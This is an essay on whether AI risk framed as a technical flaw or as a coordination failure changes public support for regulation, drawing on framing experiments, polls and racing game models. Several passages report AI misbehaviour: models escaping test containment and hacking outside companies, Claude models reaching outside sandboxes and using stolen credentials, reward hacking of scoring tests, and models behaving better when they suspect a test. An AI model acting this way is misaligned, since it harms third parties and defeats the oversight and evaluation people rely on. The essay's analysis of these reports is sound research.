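# AI risk described as a coordination failure or as a technical flaw: effects on support for regulation

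## The competing explanations and how their effects are measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because the systems act outside human control. Researchers, company employees and campaigners who accept this explain the danger in different ways. Some say developers cannot yet build systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Others say competition drives each developer to move faster than it would choose to alone, and some blame the small number of companies that own the technology. The explanation voters hear may affect which law they want, or whether they think any law would help.

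### Frames and causes

Communication researchers study such differences as framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. What a writer leaves out can matter as much as what is included. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four. Entman's example was American news coverage of the cold war, in which journalists treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

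In the technical-flaw frame, AI risk comes from defects in how developers design, train or test their systems. In the coordination-failure frame, it comes from competition in which each developer or state takes risks that all of them would rather avoid. In the concentrated-power frame, it comes from a few companies or people who put profit or control above the public interest.

"Systemic" is a poor label for a message because it can describe either a coordination failure or concentrated power. A coordination failure needs no culprit, since every laboratory could have conscientious people in charge and still cut corners for fear of its rivals. If the problem is concentrated power, listeners can blame a company, and people can be angry with a company in a way that they can't be angry with an incentive. A campaigner who tests a "systemic" message and finds that it works therefore can't tell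 whether people responded to the account of incentives or to having someone to blame.

### One incident, three tellings

An incident from July 2026 shows that the same facts can be explained in very different ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

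The technical explanation appears in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. It attributes the incident to a "malfunction during testing" and a failure of containment, and reports that both companies responded by reinforcing their safeguards. A reader who accepts this account will want sturdier test environments and better-behaved models, but could also support regulation of the equipment. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, two members of Congress introduced a bill after the incident that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

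Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the same break-in as one of several alarming disclosures from companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. The article centres on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. According to its text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories accuse nobody and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberate pacing, not to impose an immediate slowdown. Axios also reports a statement that fits the dilemma a little less well. OpenAI's chief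 executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. A company can evidently stop alone for a while, so the coordination argument has to be about restraint that lasts long enough to put a company at a disadvantage.

Rivalry can also be used to argue against regulation. In the race-to-win frame, AI is a contest that one's own country must win, so a rule that slows domestic companies helps the other side. Associated Press journalists reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that President Trump has resisted a slowdown out of concern that China would gain an advantage. An advocate who talks about competition to win support for a joint slowdown may therefore remind listeners of a reason to speed up.

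The advocacy group Public Citizen and its co-signatories held OpenAI responsible for the incident. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), they wrote that it "arose from decisions OpenAI made", since the company determined what the system could do, designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. They asked for a congressional investigation and legally binding standards. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, the group's J.B. Branch extended the criticism to "Big Tech" and called for mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reports and regulators with the power to remove dangerous systems. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* goes further, arguing that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the largest technology firms. On that view, a safer test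 environment would not solve the main problem.

All three accounts could be true together. OpenAI's containment failed, the company was competing hard, and its managers made the decisions. But the published versions differ in the remedies they propose, the authorities they address and how angry their tone is, as well as in the cause they stress. If a researcher gave one group the Axios article and another the Public Citizen letter, a difference in their answers could come from any of these. A clean test would change only the explanation and keep the event, its severity and the proposed law the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with the technical-flaw and coordination-failure explanations of catastrophic AI risk.

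### How a framing experiment works

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a large study of AI and jobs, illustrates the usual design. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups read a short statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced depending on the group. The fourth, a control group of 3,304 people, read no statement. Readers had to answer questions about their text correctly before continuing, and then all respondents answered the same policy questions.

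Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and every other trait, measured or not. Any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the text. The treatment effect is the average answer in the group that read the text minus the average in the control group. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, after adjustment for respondents' characteristics.

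Even here, the 6.7 points measure the effect of the whole pessimistic statement, not of the cause alone. The statement predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and it also promised policies to protect workers.

Without randomisation, it is hard to tell which part of a message persuaded people. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups, who registered their reactions on dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from technology executives and failed to persuade conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. For the second round the firm replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". The incident may well have had that effect, but the firm also swapped another argument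 and added an open acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction, and either change could have contributed.

Some experiments change only the wording. In a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when they described the same option as 400 deaths. Explanations of AI risk also differ in content, since a text about competition contains different claims from a text about faulty training. Readers may therefore change their minds because they have learned something, and the result will depend on how well each text is argued.

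Wording alone seems to matter less for AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American readers articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or in mechanical terms. The wording did not substantially change readers' views on matters such as who is responsible for harm or whether humans may lose control. A separate group read articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views did shift. The lack of a substantial wording effect therefore cannot be explained by people never changing their minds about AI in a single sitting.

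### Support, salience, efficacy and action

Advocates tend to speak of a message that "works", but a message can raise one outcome and leave the others where they were.

Policy support is stated agreement with a rule or law, usually measured on a five- or seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The level of support depends on how specific the question is. Battiston and colleagues found that their pessimistic text raised general demand for intervention, but support for constraints on big technology companies rose only marginally, and by a similar amount whichever of the three statements people had read.

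Pollsters use "salience" to mean the importance people give an issue compared with other issues, whereas Entman uses it to mean how noticeable a piece of information is to readers. The standard polling measure is an open question about the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, from February 2026, 29% of Americans named some aspect of government and 20% named immigration. People can favour strict rules on AI but rarely think about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The public broadly wanted regulation but ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The surveys were conducted in June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident, and the ranking may have changed since.

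Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together, or through government, can solve a problem. Its opposite is fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. People can worry about AI while holding either belief. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he fears for his job, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was describing his own power, not what voters or governments could achieve. A good questionnaire measures belief in personal power and belief in collective power separately. Some liberal participants in the Engagious groups doubted collective action. They favoured specific rules but suspected that companies would flout them or that government would enforce them badly.

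Mobilisation is political action, such as signing a petition, contacting a representative or voting on the issue. Almost 43% of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed said they would sign a petition on automation and AI, but only about 3% went on to sign one. Although the pessimistic statement affected demand for intervention, it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness by about three percentage points. The researchers could not match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so these results cover only intentions to sign.

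The wider literature shows the same pattern. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when people met competing frames, as they do in real campaigns when opponents respond with a counter-frame. Effects also fade over time. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the differences in policy preferences between the groups had disappeared.

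### How many people an experiment needs

A well-designed experiment can still miss a real effect if too few people take part. Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result when the effect exists. Many disciplines aim for 80%, according to EGAP's guide *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*.

To compare results across different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of 0.15 points. The lecture notes *ECON6037 Experimental Economics* contain the usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size. With the effect *d* in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

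n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 reflects the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 reflects 80% power. The top of the fraction is 15.68. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, *d*² is 0.01, and each group needs about 1,570 people. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations needs about 64 per group. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

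The same formula can be solved for the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect. A survey of 900 people in four groups has 225 in each, so the smallest effect it can reliably detect is the square root of 15.68 ÷ 225, or about 0.26. The experiment *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* divided 1,200 Americans into four groups of roughly 300, which lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.23.

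Effects in this field are often smaller than that. The 6.7-point effect that Battiston and colleagues found is about 0.14 standard deviations, and a study with 225 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. They also compared a gloomy text with no text. Two texts that both warn about AI, and differ only in the cause they give, would probably differ less in their effects.

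When a small study finds no difference between two explanations, that is only weak evidence that their effects are the same. EGAP also warns that a significant estimate from an underpowered study probably overstates the effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 and each group has 225 people. The estimate will be significant only if it is about 0.18 or more, nearly double the true effect. Comparing several frames requires even larger groups. Three frames make three pairs, and a common correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false positive by the number of comparisons. Each group then needs about 2,100 people to detect an effect of 0.1.

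### Ceiling effects

A large sample does not help if nearly everyone already agrees. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. That October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

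When 80% of people already agree, even a perfect message can add only 20 points. This is a ceiling effect, where answers are already so close to the top of the scale that a frame has little room to raise them. When opinion is evenly divided, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations equals five points, which means persuading one in ten of the people who do not yet agree. At 80% agreement, the same effect equals four points but means persuading one in five of them, and they are presumably the hardest to persuade. If two explanations then produce the same result, they may be equally persuasive, or the question may have been too easy to agree with to reveal a difference. Engagious found a similar pattern in its first round, where participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk.

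The room for agreement to rise also varies by party. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so a frame that appeals equally to both could seem to work better among Republicans simply because more of them have yet to agree.

One way around the problem is to ask questions that involve trade-offs. The AP-NORC respondents could call every goal important without giving anything up, and many did. Most also gave high importance to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Gallup instead asks people to choose the most important problem. A survey can likewise ask whether respondents would still back a safety rule if it delayed useful products or let a foreign competitor catch up. Far fewer people are likely to start at the top of the scale on such a question.

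## The case for calling AI risk a technical flaw

The strongest case for the technical-flaw frame starts with how developers make AI systems. They train a very large network of numbers, adjusting it repeatedly until its answers score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read those numbers and work out everything the finished model will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". If so, a careful developer with no competitors could still release something dangerous.

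### How a careful developer can cause harm

The problem of mis-specified goals arises because a developer has to turn what it wants into something a computer can score, and the score never captures everything. peralice (2026) describes a small example in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, was given the task of making software run faster. It did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its solution to the cases used for scoring. The score rewarded good test results, which aren't quite the same as good software. The difference matters more when a model manages something people depend on.

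Models also behave unexpectedly in settings that nobody prepared them for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real third parties. This could have happened without greed or haste, although either may have been present.

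A test by AISI itself comes closer to the case of a developer with no rival. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI has no competitors, so harm can occur without commercial pressure on the tester. But AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that accompany general releases. The model also came from a company with many rivals, and the incident doesn't show whether Anthropic would have built the same model without commercial pressure.

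More testing helps, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,800 tests, that chance is still 5% when *p* is about 1 in 600. So a model that passes every test could still have a failure rate of up to 1 in 600, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail more than 1,600 times over a million similar tasks. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a clean record for one model is a weak guide to its successor.

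### Why advocates expect this description to win support

Advocates who call AI risk a technical flaw can demonstrate the defect, measure it and show whether it is shrinking. In November 2026 Anthropic published figures on how often its models break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of them, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. An advocate can cite the 39% as evidence that the danger exists and the fall to 3.1% as evidence that work on it reduces it.

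But the figure depends heavily on what the tester counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic test, Siren, in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful just outside. Mythos 5.2 and the company's other recent models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. According to Faisal, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A campaigner could therefore cite "up to a third" and a company spokesman "under 2%" for the same models in the same test.

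Simple measures also reduce the defect. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules in the model's instructions made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Newer models do better without such help, but Anthropic has not fully established why, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on the test. 杨 adds that the company warns against reading the results as rates of escape in real use.

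A technical flaw is also not a partisan issue. People can want a machine that does what its makers intend without disliking large companies or trusting foreign governments. Some polling fits this view. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with only five points between Democrats and Republicans. But these voters agree on a remedy, and they could want it because they distrust the engineering, the owners or both.

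The idea is also familiar. People know that engineers crash-test cars, manufacturers recall faulty appliances and investigators publish reports on plane crashes. An advocate can use that knowledge without first explaining why rational competitors might all make a choice they regret. All this is only a reasonable guess about persuasion. Even the Engagious focus groups could not isolate the effect of a concrete incident.

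### From defects to rules

If developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, the obvious rule is to test it before release. AISI already does so, and the UK government says it also tests after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. A law could make passing such a test a condition of release, but it would need a pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's assessment of biological threats leaves unclear what score would have triggered stricter measures. With sandboxes, a regulator would likewise have to decide whether 3.1% is good enough.

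Audits would let outsiders check the company's own account. METR (2026), a non-profit AI evaluator, examined Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An audit law could give evaluators a legal right to access and stop the company from editing their summaries. Outside scrutiny has already revealed problems. An external partner saw the earlier Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it as low severity. Anthropic also missed one of its four hacking incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then identified it while assembling records to share with METR.

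Shutdown requirements follow from the same doubt about how models will behave. If a model may do something its makers did not intend, they need a reliable way to stop it. The bill that two members of Congress introduced after the Hugging Face break-in is meant to ensure they have one. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so for openly released models this approach relies almost entirely on testing before release.

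Incident reporting would let developers learn from each other's failures. All four incidents in Anthropic's report happened in tests from the same outside partner. If that partner also builds tests for other developers, reporting the configuration error quickly could help them avoid repeating it.

People who explain AI risk in other ways also support these policies. Public Citizen, which blames the companies, wants mandatory testing, audits and incident reports too. A voter can therefore support an audit law without accepting the technical explanation. That explanation doesn't readily suggest breaking up large companies or agreeing with other countries to slow down AI development.

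### The company will fix it

People expect manufacturers to repair defects. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reads like the title of a phone review. A reader might well conclude that the company is handling the problem and that a law is unnecessary. Messages about technological fixes for climate change raise the same worry.

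Companies do make repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models look for ways out so that staff can patch the weaknesses.

Defenders of the technical-flaw frame reply that repairs are slower and less complete than they sound. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, accepts that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after the incidents of summer 2026, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the technology. In an earlier round of AISI testing, the time testers needed to find a general way round the safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Yet every system could still be bypassed in some way, according to the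 UK government.

This is a good argument for regulation, but an audience may never reach it. Carmakers fix faults too, and the case for recall laws is that drivers shouldn't have to rely on the maker's goodwill. An advocate who quotes the fall from 39% to 3.1% without making that argument may help the company argue that it doesn't need regulation.

### When a model suspects a test

The appeal of calling AI risk a technical flaw is that flaws can be measured, but measuring them is getting harder. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models, including of when someone is testing them. Awareness of a test does no damage unless it leads the model to behave better than it otherwise would.

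peralice found signs of this in an experiment that changed one line. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the extra line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so the 3.1% sandbox figure may flatter Mythos 5.2 as well.

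Anthropic's own audit offers similar evidence, though its importance is unclear. According to cheema, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts. For Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, the share was 36%. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

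Defenders can answer that awareness of testing is one more property to measure, and that peralice's one-line change is an easy way to start. Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work, and regulators can rely more on monitoring and incident reports after release. That shifts the emphasis among the policies without abandoning any of them. But AISI reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. An advocate who tells the public that the problem is measurable will also have to say that the tools for measuring it are becoming less reliable as the models improve.

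### Accidents without a faulty part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce catastrophes however good their components are. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) attributes this to systems being both complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators can't follow, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Replacing a component doesn't remove the danger, because the accident came from how the components combined.

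The Claude hacking incidents partly fit this description. The internet connection was the one plain mistake. But the models' instructions also described a simulation, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Each of these two choices made sense on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that locally reasonable choices can interact to undermine safety, and adds that incentives may favour releasing a system despite unresolved doubts.

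Perrow's theory is not mainly about such incentives. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he distinguished normal accidents from the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion, which he blamed on serious managerial failures. Neither kind of accident fits well with telling the public to look for a fault in the product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises 2018 work by Matthijs Maas that links the two more closely. He argues that AI is prone to normal accidents both because it is complex and opaque and because its designers have competing objectives and race one another.

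Perrow's pessimism has critics. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on studies of organisations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents, and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work like one of these organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that systems safety engineers already include a system's operation and management when they look for hazards. An audit on this model would examine a company's procedures and who has the authority to stop a release, as well as the software.

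That answers much of Perrow's challenge, but it relies on a very broad idea of a technical flaw. An auditor who finds that a company cut its testing short can record the procedure as defective and order a better one. If the company cut the tests because a rival was about to release a stronger model, the new procedure will face the same pressure.

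## The case for calling AI risk a coordination failure

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An inspector could have ordered them to turn the brake back on, but the pressure would have remained and might well have led to another shortcut.

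Researchers had usually sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that these categories cover only the last step before the harm. They also examine how a technology changes the incentives people face and how existing incentives shape the technology, which they call a structural perspective. One test for a structural risk is whether one person acting differently would change it much. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same because others face the same incentives. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped spread the war, although the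 trains ran as intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the term "structural" to competition and also to monopoly, which could result if AI favours big companies. Later that year, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published a paper on the role of cooperation in responsible AI development. Cooperation is the natural remedy if no developer can reduce the danger alone.

### How competition changes the safety that teams choose

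*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

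A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

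s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by departing alone. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25. If both took full precautions it would be 0.5, yet either could do better still by cutting a little, so full precautions don't last.

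Knowledge makes things worse, which surprised the researchers. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

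A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead, so a close race is the most dangerous. Whatever the teams know about capability, the danger falls when there is less enmity between them, or when capability matters more relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins.

Two of these results are awkward for campaigners. Risk in the model is lower with fewer teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, which would leave fewer groups in control of the technology. Risk also rises when teams have more information, whereas advocates of coordination usually want more transparency. This second conflict is only partial, because the hazardous information is about capability, and teams in the model have no way to show each other how careful they are being. The researchers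 also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

The model assumes that haste is dangerous and that one winner takes the prize, so it can't show that either is true of AI. Later researchers changed some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, careful developers spend more on safety and move more slowly, and the race can be short or long.

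People playing such a game do feel competitive pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could arise not only from a taste for risk but also from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Unlike real developers, the players had no company staff or reputation to consider. But they bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the developer, which gives real developers less reason to hold back.

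### Two laboratories, two different games

A smaller example shows what a law would have to change. Two laboratories each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is laboratory A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each rush or be careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each laboratory gains by breaking its promise even if it trusts the other completely.

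Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any laboratory that rushes. A laboratory that rushes then gets 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, while a careful laboratory still gets 3 and 1, so being careful is better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if every laboratory that rushed were caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, a penalty of 2 averages 1, and laboratories are indifferent between rushing and being careful. If the law covers A but not B, A is careful, B rushes, and A gets 1, the worst payoff in the table.

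The prisoner's dilemma depends on the reward of 4 for rushing alone. Suppose that reward falls to 2, perhaps because a rushed system would probably harm its own maker. A laboratory now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful (3 against 2) and to rush if its rival rushes (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a laboratory should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Trust, or inspections that let each side see what the other is doing, would be enough without penalties.

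Strictly speaking, "coordination failure" means only that players in an assurance game, which has two stable outcomes, are stuck in the worse one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual caution isn't stable, and economists would usually call that a collective action problem. Public debate uses "coordination" for both, although the prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement and the assurance game mainly for reassurance.

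Writers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. Axios called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the same matrix for states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper then rejects that matrix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, that racing raises several risks, and that it makes rivals more likely to race too. They think the 4 in the example is too high. If they are right, governments have less need for a treaty with heavy penalties and more need to correct mistaken beliefs about the value of winning.

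### Who makes the argument in 2026

The most prominent advocates of this argument in 2026 work for the companies in the race. thezvi noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. thezvi also noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

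Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. His colleague Geoff Penington pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. This is one practical reason the companies would need a government's help to slow down, even if they all wanted to.

The statement is vaguer about the danger than about the competition. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, accused it of "softpedaling". He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and allowed more people to sign. Describing the problem as competitive pressure suits this purpose, because people can agree that they are all going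 too fast without agreeing on how badly it might end.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly, as CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. Under the plan, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

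Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits because of it, and pushes rivals to copy it. In the two-laboratory example, this would raise the payoff for being careful alone. He calls the effect powerful but accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real", and by November he evidently thought that good examples weren't enough. He also opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This race-to-win frame appears in the same essay as a plea for restraint, so a reader could take away either message.

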